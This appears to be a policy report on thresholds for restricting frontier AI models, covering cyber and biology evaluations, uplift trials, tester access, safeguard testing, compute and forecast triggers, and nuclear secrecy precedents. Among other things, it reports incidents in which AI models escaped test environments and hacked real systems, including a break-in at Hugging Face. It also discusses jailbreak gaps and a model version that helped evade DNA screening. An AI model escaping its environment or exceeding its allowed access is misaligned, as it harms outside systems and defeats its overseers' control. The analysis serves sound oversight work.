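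The way testers organise the work can matter even more. Anthropic set teams of AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Johnson reports that agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266. The coordinated team used about four times as many tokens, which probably explains only part of the more than twelvefold gain. A tester who tried only the first arrangement would have badly underestimated what the agents could do.

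Whether a test is fair depends partly on the price of each attempt. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with the cheaper model. Those extra attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. But XBOW's head of AI told Johnson that cheap models given more time now overtake leading ones on some tasks, whereas six months earlier they would have got lost.

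Claims about how many months one model is behind another have the same weakness. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind comparable closed models on narrow cyber tasks, and at least seven months behind on its cyber range. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models, using nine benchmarks that also covered mathematics and natural science. AISI adds that it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.

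A low score shows only that the model did not do the task with the tools and budget it was given. Before treating the score as clearance, an official would want evidence that extra spending had stopped helping and that competent testers had tried hard to make the model succeed. Deliberately weak testing makes a missed ability more likely, but honest testers in a hurry can miss one too.

### Biology tests on paper

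Cyber testers can observe a model attacking a simulated network. Biology testers rely on substitutes for the real task, because it would be irresponsible to have a model help make a dangerous pathogen as a test.

Knowledge tests are the most common type of evaluation. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, and the candidate must pick out every correct statement from a list. One leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, who each answered questions in their own specialities. A novice would otherwise need an expert for this sort of help. But the questions already contain the relevant observations, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look wrong before asking why.

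In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model for hours or days as an attacker might and judge whether its answers would get someone past the hard steps. Unlike a multiple-choice test, this lets them follow up on vague answers and catch plausible-sounding mistakes. But two experts may judge the same transcript differently, and without a comparison group they cannot tell how much an attacker would have learned from a search engine.

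Developers have begun to test whether models can do research themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, using 21 results from seven academics. In another test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests matter more as laboratories automate, because a person who can send instructions to a robot needs less manual laboratory skill. So far the evidence is limited, because the first test used a small sample and the second took place in simulation.

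OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity but one level lower, "High", for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Outside testing is broadly consistent with a smaller change in biology. The biosecurity group SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable but not distinctly better than earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

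### Trials with novices

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they come closest to answering the question a rule-maker cares about. Two 2026 trials used models of about the same age and reached very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices, 47 of them with a technical background, computer-based problems from eight biology test sets. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

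The pooled figure of 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, not of average scores, because the largest improvement on any single test was about fourfold. Someone who goes from 20% to 50% correct multiplies their score by 2.5 but their odds of a correct answer by 4. The study's ten participants without a technical background alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order, everybody knew which condition they were in, and some had experience testing or prompting models. These flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The figure may even be too low as a measure of what the models offered, because the models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

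In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus as a stand-in. They worked without a teacher or a written protocol. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

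The study failed to find an effect, which is weaker than finding evidence that there is none. Few people finished in either group, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between their completion rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with models got through. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the main result proved too imprecise to be useful, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison.

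The gap between the two studies most likely comes from the laboratory itself. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had to choose materials from an inventory full of irrelevant ones, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups in that study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work. Newer models can't explain the gap, because both studies used models from around mid-2025. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Hong and colleagues found the smaller effect using models without safety classifiers.

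The laboratory trial can reassure officials only for a short time. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and because its participants worked alone, it provides little evidence about what a small team with some training could do. The results also appeared six months after the last session. If a rule required a trial like this before officials could act on a model, the developer would usually have replaced the model by the time they acted. Such trials are more useful for checking cheaper written tests. If people who do well on those tests keep failing in the laboratory, a high written score should count for less.

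Companies have already acted on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices on acquiring a bioweapon showed notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter protections it gave Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A company can reasonably add a filter on such limited evidence because it can easily remove the filter later. A government would need stronger evidence before imposing restrictions that are burdensome and hard to undo.

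### How much outside testers can see

Results from an independent tester carry more weight than a developer's own, but only if the tester had proper access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- AL1, or black-box access: testers put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built or tested it.
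- AL2, or grey-box access: testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information.
- AL3, or white-box access: testers can inspect the model fully and train it further, with comprehensive information about its data, safeguards and earlier results.

More access mainly helps testers avoid missing an ability. Training the model further, for example, may bring out skills that ordinary prompting doesn't. Access also reduces false alarms, because testers who can rerun an odd result are less likely to report a fluke. Even at AL1, the developer can supply a version without refusals or filters. This may be its most valuable concession, because testers who get only the public product can't tell whether a failure comes from the model's limits or its safeguards.

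The time evaluators have with a model matters as much. AISI and another outside group had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio completed its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access, and AISI ran its Zero Energy tests on the same model over four days in the week before release. Charnock and colleagues regard more than 20 working days of access as the generous end of the range.

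Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 might suit cases where a decision about releasing the model depends on the result. Reclassification is at least as serious a decision, so the same standard seems right, especially when the evaluation finds no dangerous capability. Developers will object that a tester with wide access to an unguarded model could leak its secrets or misuse it. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with supervised sites, restricted accounts and confidentiality agreements. Those measures could plausibly work for a handful of established testers, but less plausibly for a long list. A different problem is that nobody outside government validates the classified US cyber benchmark, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

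### Dangerous abilities and failed safeguards

GPT-6.2 Astra can break through a hardened network, and the public version has safeguards meant to stop customers from using it that way. These are separate findings, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports on capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how to distinguish weak safeguards from greater capability. SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model and different protections. One early version had its outer filters switched off, leaving only the refusals trained into the model. It rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full public safeguards refused such requests throughout. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI fixed it before release, supplying an updated version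 that refused every such request. These results were not evidence that the model had become better at biology.

Safeguard scores can also be misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if one technique among the remaining 8.5% works reliably, an attacker can use it every time.

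A finding about what a model can do supports restrictions on its weights and on versions with fewer safeguards. These could include tighter security at the company, a licence requirement for sending the weights abroad, or a ban on publishing them. The finding doesn't by itself justify closing a public service whose safeguards work. OpenAI followed this logic with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated Critical. It released the model to the public with safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users.

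A finding that safeguards failed supports limits on hosted access, such as a pause, closer monitoring or checks on who the users are, until a new test shows that the repair works. The limits should be stricter when the safeguards were blocking a more dangerous ability. A jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could be an emergency, but the same jailbreak of a model that can barely write a working exploit would mainly embarrass its developer.

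Safeguard results matter less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can usually train the refusals away and run the model without the developer's filters. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July tests, when its developer, Moonshot, was days from publishing the weights. Better refusals would have made little lasting difference. The important finding for the release decision was the model's capability, which was well below that of the leading American models.

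### Abilities that surface elsewhere

People also discover what models can do by using them. In 2025, a group used Anthropic's coding agent in a spying campaign, which showed what the model could do against real organisations. Such evidence is hard to turn into a score because the attackers and the model worked together, and without a comparison group nobody can say how far the attackers would have got alone.

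A model's abilities are sometimes discovered by accident. Johnson refers to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models escaped their test environments and hacked into systems on the internet. Such an incident shows that a model can hack a real target, which a test on a cyber range cannot show, but investigators have to reconstruct the conditions afterwards. A reclassification rule that counted only scheduled test results would exclude this evidence, so it would be better to let a credible discovery or incident trigger a new evaluation, with temporary restrictions in the meantime if the danger looked serious enough.

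## Setting the threshold

A rule must state which finding changes a model's status. Companies and governments have used or proposed five kinds of trigger: the amount of computing used in training, a test score, measured uplift, a failure to rule out an ability, and a forecast of what the next model will do. The triggers that give the earliest warning are the weakest evidence of danger. A developer knows the computing budget before training starts, while the results of an uplift trial may arrive after the model's successor is on sale.

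### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Measuring it takes almost no extra effort, because the developer has to plan it before renting the chips. For an ordinary language model, the main stage of training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the January 2025 export rule that BIS has now deleted. Small developers can also see immediately that a compute threshold does not apply to them.

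But compute is an input to training, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to a reply in the same thread, "most" leaves open the possibility that Mythos and Fable used more. So a 10²⁶ threshold would have missed some strong models, but the disclosure doesn't show that it would have missed the two in the June order.

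Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Since June it has proposed 10²⁵ instead, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress.

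Compute thresholds are better for deciding which developers must test than for deciding which models to restrict. OpenAI makes roughly this division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses the compute thresholds in the law, while its own system for managing severe risks does not.

### Test scores

A test score is direct evidence of what a model can do, and it is often cheap to get, as the Zero Energy runs showed. Replacing tests as models outgrow them costs more. When GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser vulnerabilities made public more recently. A law that set a pass mark on ExploitBench would already have been out of date.

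Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests the company specified in advance, with 1% of compute set aside for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. The October 2024 version dropped all three. The company had concluded that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too soon, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also judged the science too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

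OpenAI and Anthropic now define their thresholds in words and treat scores as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and one for automated research. It has none for cyber capabilities, which led to the June order.

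Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Neither rating rules out release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI (2026) called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

Verbal definitions last longer than scores but are much vaguer. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether Zero Energy is a "hardened" target, or how many systems count as "many." A company can tolerate this when it judges itself, but if it faces criminal penalties, it needs to know beforehand what will trigger them. A public rule would therefore do better to set the definition in law and let the testing body publish, and regularly replace, the tests that count as evidence for it.

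### Measured uplift

Uplift is the most direct evidence of danger, but measuring it takes the most resources. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time, not counting staff and materials.

Even that trial was too small to base a legal trigger on. Suppose a model doubled the 6.6% completion rate of the novices who worked without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. In a trial the size of theirs, such a model would usually not trigger a rule that required a statistically significant result.

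The choice of participants also limits what a trial can establish. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a trial with students is reasonable evidence about them. Its higher threshold concerns a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars that could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Recruiting dozens of such teams for a randomized trial is not practical, so any finding at that level will depend on expert judgment.

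Cyber evaluations need human comparison groups less, because when a model crosses a hardened network alone in every attempt, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, it hardly matters how much faster a human helper would have been.

### Failing to rule an ability out

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the weights and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, experts had seen the model break out of a hardened browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

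In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which it described as a precaution. These protections combine tighter security with filters against weapons-related requests. The company had not established that the model crossed its biological weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. That uncertainty was enough under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which let a model keep the ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

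Testing for this trigger takes few resources, since testers can stop as soon as they have serious doubts, but acting on it takes more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It was responding partly to the Astra finding and partly to an incident in which agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

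The main weakness of this trigger is that doubt gets easier to raise as models improve. Once models get nearly full marks on every written biology test, those tests can't rule out a dangerous ability in any of them, so every new model sets off the trigger by default. The standard of proof also depends on who applies it. A developer judging its own model can accept weak evidence, while a suspicious official can keep asking for more, since no amount of testing proves that a jailbreak doesn't exist. Failure to rule out an ability therefore supports a short restriction, with a date by which someone must give an answer, much better than it supports an open-ended one.

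### Forecasts

A developer that relies on a forecast can act before the dangerous model exists. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met by a forecast. The company tracks this ability because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective training by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' normal progress. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 filing, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold based on what it expected, not what it had observed.

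A forecast provides lead time, which is useful because security that can keep out a state's hackers may take longer to build than the next model. But outsiders can't check a forecast until it comes true or fails. The definition has also been hard to settle. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, when it decided that steady overall progress would not count even if AI tools were doing much of the work.

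In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes tracking perplexity, a measure that several companies could share. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and would not go beyond them until they could monitor their models better. Measuring perplexity takes few resources, but publishing the results gives competitors a clearer view of a company's progress.

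Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Models would take eleven months to cross that range on the old trend but less than seven weeks on the new one, so an official who had planned around the old trend would have very little time to act.

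Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token without making its models better. Measuring per character would remove that problem, but the developers would still need to use the same test text, and OpenAI's comes from its own private code. Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

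Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses prediction more modestly. It sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests, which should be triggered before a model reaches a dangerous level. That seems the right role for forecasts in a public rule too. They can justify earlier tests and better security, but they are weak grounds for restricting a model that customers already use, because they are about a different model.

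### What is already available elsewhere

In June Anthropic argued that the finding against Fable 5 mattered little because several other models could do the same. This makes sense, because if anyone can download an open-weight model that gives equivalent help, restricting one company's product seriously harms its customers but only slightly inconveniences an attacker. It may even make things worse, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

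A threshold set relative to the best available model can miss large gains that build up over several releases, because the baseline rises with each one. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule restricts any model at least 50% more capable than the best one already available, and that each release is 10% more capable than the last. No release would trigger the rule, and each developer could truthfully say it had added very little, but after eight releases the best model would be more than twice as capable as the one they started from.

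Claims of equivalence can also be narrower than they sound. For example, Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted. Reliability matters too, because a model that finishes a cyber range every time is far more useful to an attacker than one that, like Kimi K3, finishes it once in ten attempts.

The threshold also depends on which abilities count as already available. An ability found in an open-weight model should count, because nobody can withdraw the model. An ability found only in a rival's hosted model should not count if that model's safeguards work, since attackers can't easily get at the ability and officials could restrict that model as well. If the same simple trick defeats two companies' safeguards, that is a reason to investigate both.

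Anthropic's policy suggests a way to avoid a moving baseline. For the higher of its two biological thresholds, it compares what a team could do with the new model with what the team could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Later releases don't change that baseline. The company considers rivals' models separately, when it decides whether to go ahead despite the risk. If it relies on the argument that other developers pose much the same risk anyway, its risk report must compare its models and protections with theirs, and describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

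Rivals' behaviour has already weakened one promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 it has committed only to its own plans, while recommending stricter measures for the industry as a whole. It will still delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors.

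A government could make the same separation more firmly than a company can. It would decide a model's status by comparing it with what was available on a fixed date, and consider what is available now only when setting restrictions. A model could then be officially sensitive and still be on sale. Eventually every new model will exceed a fixed baseline, so officials would need to review the date openly every year or two instead of letting each release shift it.

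### How often a flag is right

Even a well-chosen threshold will produce false alarms, often more than people expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials test 20 models and 2 of them are dangerous, meaning that they would give attackers serious help outside the test. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, perhaps because some models answer written biology questions well but would be little help in a laboratory.

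On average, the test flags 1.6 of the 2 dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 harmless ones, so about 47% of flags (1.6 of 3.4) are correct. The test is fairly good, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false flags.

| Result | Dangerous models (expected) | Harmless models (expected) | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
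| Not yet tested | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| One test, flagged | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |
| One test, clear | 0.4 | 16.2 | 2% |
| Two independent tests, both flagged | 1.28 | 0.18 | 88% |
| Flagged, then clear on an independent retest | 0.32 | 1.62 | 16% |

Requiring two positive tests makes a flag much more trustworthy, but it also raises the average number of dangerous models missed from 0.4 to 0.72. Officials who demand certainty before acting have to accept those extra misses.

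The 88% figure depends on the tests being independent, which real tests seldom are. Two written biology tests will tend to overrate the same models. If a harmless model flagged by one test had a 50% chance of being flagged by the other, two flags would be right only about 59% of the time. Pairing a written test with a laboratory exercise would be better than using two written tests.

How often a flag is right also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows precisely. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, a single flag from the same test would be right about 7% of the time. Officials should therefore trust a flag on a leading developer's newest model more than the same flag on a small model from two years ago.

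### How much certainty a restriction needs

Whether 47% is enough depends on what officials propose to do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. If it is harmless, restricting it wastes *C*, the cost of a wrong restriction. If it is dangerous, restricting it averts a loss of *L*, after subtracting what the restriction itself costs. On average, restricting does more good than harm when

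*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Expanding the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With invented values of *C* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold for a short hold of a few days is 1/10, or 10%. For a restriction lasting many months, invented values of *C* = 12 and *L* = 10 give a threshold of 12/22, or about 55%. The cost, *C*, rises steeply because customers move to other suppliers and don't come back. The loss averted, *L*, hardly rises because the example assumes that most of the danger comes in the first days, before defenders have patched the flaws that the model can find.

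One flag puts the probability at 47%, which therefore supports a hold but not a long restriction. Two independent flags would support either. The untested model, at 10%, is exactly at the bar for a hold, so "we cannot rule it out" can justify a brief delay in release. In this example, one clean retest after a flag would not end the hold, because the probability would still be 16%, above the bar. A second clean retest would lower it to about 4%, below the bar.

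*L* depends on how much of the same help attackers could get from other models. If open-weight models could provide 80% of it, *L* would fall to 1.8 for the hold and 2 for the long restriction, and the thresholds would rise to 36% and 86%. One flag would still justify the hold, but even two independent flags would barely justify the long restriction.

*L* is only the loss that a particular restriction would avert, not the total harm of a pandemic, so the scale of that harm doesn't by itself justify restricting a model on the faintest suspicion. If a model's weights are already on thousands of computers, *L* may be close to zero however terrible the weapon. People can still choose values of *C* and *L* to get the answer they want, but publishing the estimates at least lets others dispute them.

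Each extra week of a hold harms customers more than the week before, while patches and rival releases reduce the harm the hold can prevent. Officials therefore need better evidence to extend a restriction than to impose it.

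## Nuclear information that is secret from creation

Each of those triggers requires someone to measure or predict something about a particular model. Since 1946, American law has instead treated information on certain nuclear subjects as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official knows it exists. Lawyers call this information "born secret" or "born classified", and some writers on AI policy see the doctrine as a precedent for controlling models or research.

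### A definition instead of a decision

The legal name for this information is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. 2014(y)), which takes in all information on three subjects:

- how to design, make or use atomic weapons;
- how to produce special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and the like;
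- how to use that material to generate energy.

The definition excludes only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category. A document doesn't have to be stamped to be secret, so a government booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, helps people recognise unmarked Restricted Data.

Ordinary classification covers only the government's own information, and only after an official decides that it is secret. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who thinks up a bomb design and scribbles it on a napkin. Ordinary classification would not cover the napkin, but the government could in theory seize it under the Atomic Energy Act.

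Congress chose this rule partly because it could not write a narrower one. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the first draft of the 1946 Act promised free circulation of basic science and let the government restrict only techniques. After news of Soviet spying broke, the Senate committee gave up the distinction and made everything secret until released. The senators knew that this protection would weaken, and their report described the secrets as matters "that other nations can and will discover".

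The Energy Department is supposed to release information once it can do so without undue risk to national defence and security. It decides by subject, so later discoveries within a released subject are free of this secrecy from the start. In August 1948, for example, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, released all research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or elements heavier than thorium. Information mainly about the military use of weapons can move into the ordinary secrecy system if the Defense Department agrees. Under the statute reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), the government may also move it back, and the conditions that CustomsMobile reprints include a national security interest in doing so. None of these changes follows a timetable. A House draft of the 1954 Act would have ended the secrecy of any item after three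 years unless officials found it had to continue, but Congress left that clause out.

Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. Courts can also forbid a disclosure in advance. But Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that merely possessing the data is legal, and that private researchers who have never had access to government secrets need not submit their work for review. A citizen can therefore possess Restricted Data without having been told that it is secret.

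### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has directly tested the doctrine against a publisher. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He worked from public sources and interviews with scientists, and the government did not claim that he had seen classified documents. When the Energy Department received a copy to check for accuracy, it said that parts were Restricted Data and that the article could be published with cuts and rewording. The magazine refused, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

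Warren had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart had written in that case that the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and Warren found that it had. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. This is an argument about uplift, which nobody had measured. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime. He rejected the objection that the information was already public, saying that the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere and that Morland had needed skill to pick out and combine the relevant facts.

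Saving another country some time on a weapons programme is serious harm, but it is hard to call that harm immediate. Warren relied mainly on how terrible the eventual harm might be, and an appeal court might well have disagreed. While the appeal was pending, a California programmer named Charles Hansen sent much the same information to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley on 15 September, but another Madison newspaper printed Hansen's letter the next day. The government then dropped both cases before any appeal court had ruled, and a year later it said it would prosecute nobody.

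To win the injunction, the government filed a sworn statement in which the defense secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that Morland had the basic principles right. Foreign readers could not have been sure of that before. Officials who publicly declare an AI model or method secret would similarly risk telling competitors that it works.

### Companies that invented secrets

A commercial model is more like a private invention than a magazine article. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission avoided the question of who controls such inventions by binding companies through contracts and access permits. But from 1960 several firms wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, to govern Restricted Data that companies produced without government help.

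Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act allowed the proposed rule. He argued that Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private research. His department later accepted a version without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association still called the rule unconstitutional. The commissioners remained unconvinced in 1969 and never issued the rule.

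Late that year KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, told the Commission that it was trying to produce fusion energy by firing lasers at fuel pellets. The physics overlapped with hydrogen bomb design. Without Part 26, the Commission went back to "no-fund" contracts, under which a company accepts secrecy rules without receiving money. This let private work continue, but only on terms the company agreed to.

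Keith Brueckner, a KMS physicist, spent ten years trying to patent a fuel pellet. The government kept his application secret from October 1970 to October 1974. The Patent Office then rejected it because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. In 1980 a court overturned the rejection, with the Energy Department's support, because the law bars patents only on inventions useful solely in weapons. Nuclear law can thus handle dual use by letting an inventor own an invention and profit from its peaceful uses even while its details are secret.

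SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, is the best-documented modern case. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007), and the United States Enrichment Corporation backed the work from 1996 to 2002, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that parts of the process were Restricted Data. A rule the department adopted in 1998 allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary to make such a decision about privately generated information, and required them to put it in writing and publish a notice in the Federal Register. The SILEX notice was the first of these.

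The owners did not contest the decision, and secrecy did not end the business. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that regulators later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over objections from arms control groups. Secrecy probably did the owners little harm, since they already treated the details as trade secrets and would sell to a few licensed firms at most. The same status would be much harder for a company with millions of customers around the world. Secrecy News mentions no compensation for SILEX. The Atomic Energy Act gives inventors no specific right to payment when their work becomes Restricted Data, although a government board could hear claims for awards and royalties.

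SILEX was not unique, although Secrecy News had once claimed it was. In a correction, FAS cites two former or serving heads of the Energy Department's classification office, who recalled that the government had also classified some KMS technology and another laser enrichment method. They were relying on memory, so there may be other cases. The correction also describes a 1972 notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to contact the Commission once they had *demonstrated* a process, even though the subject was already secret by law. The 1998 rule added a formal decision by a senior official. The government thus came to rely on experimental results and official decisions when dealing with private inventors, much as an AI rule would have to.

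### Secrecy orders on single inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works more like a rule based on test results, because it restricts an invention only after a finding about that invention, whatever its field. The Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications that may concern them. If an agency head believes disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The agency can renew the order every year.

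Renewal has done little to limit how long orders last. The House committee counted about 3,500 orders in force in 1980, the oldest from 1942. Orders the Energy Department had sought on privately owned applications lasted 11 years on average. In one case, the Air Force declassified radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in place until February 1975. The maker had been able to sell the tiles for a military aircraft, but it had also told the Air Force about commercial uses.

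Inventors have a right to compensation for damage that a secrecy order causes, even if the government never uses the invention. The committee called this right "more illusory than real". Since 1945 inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand orders that its patent board had requested. The department had settled eight and denied ten. Defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified.

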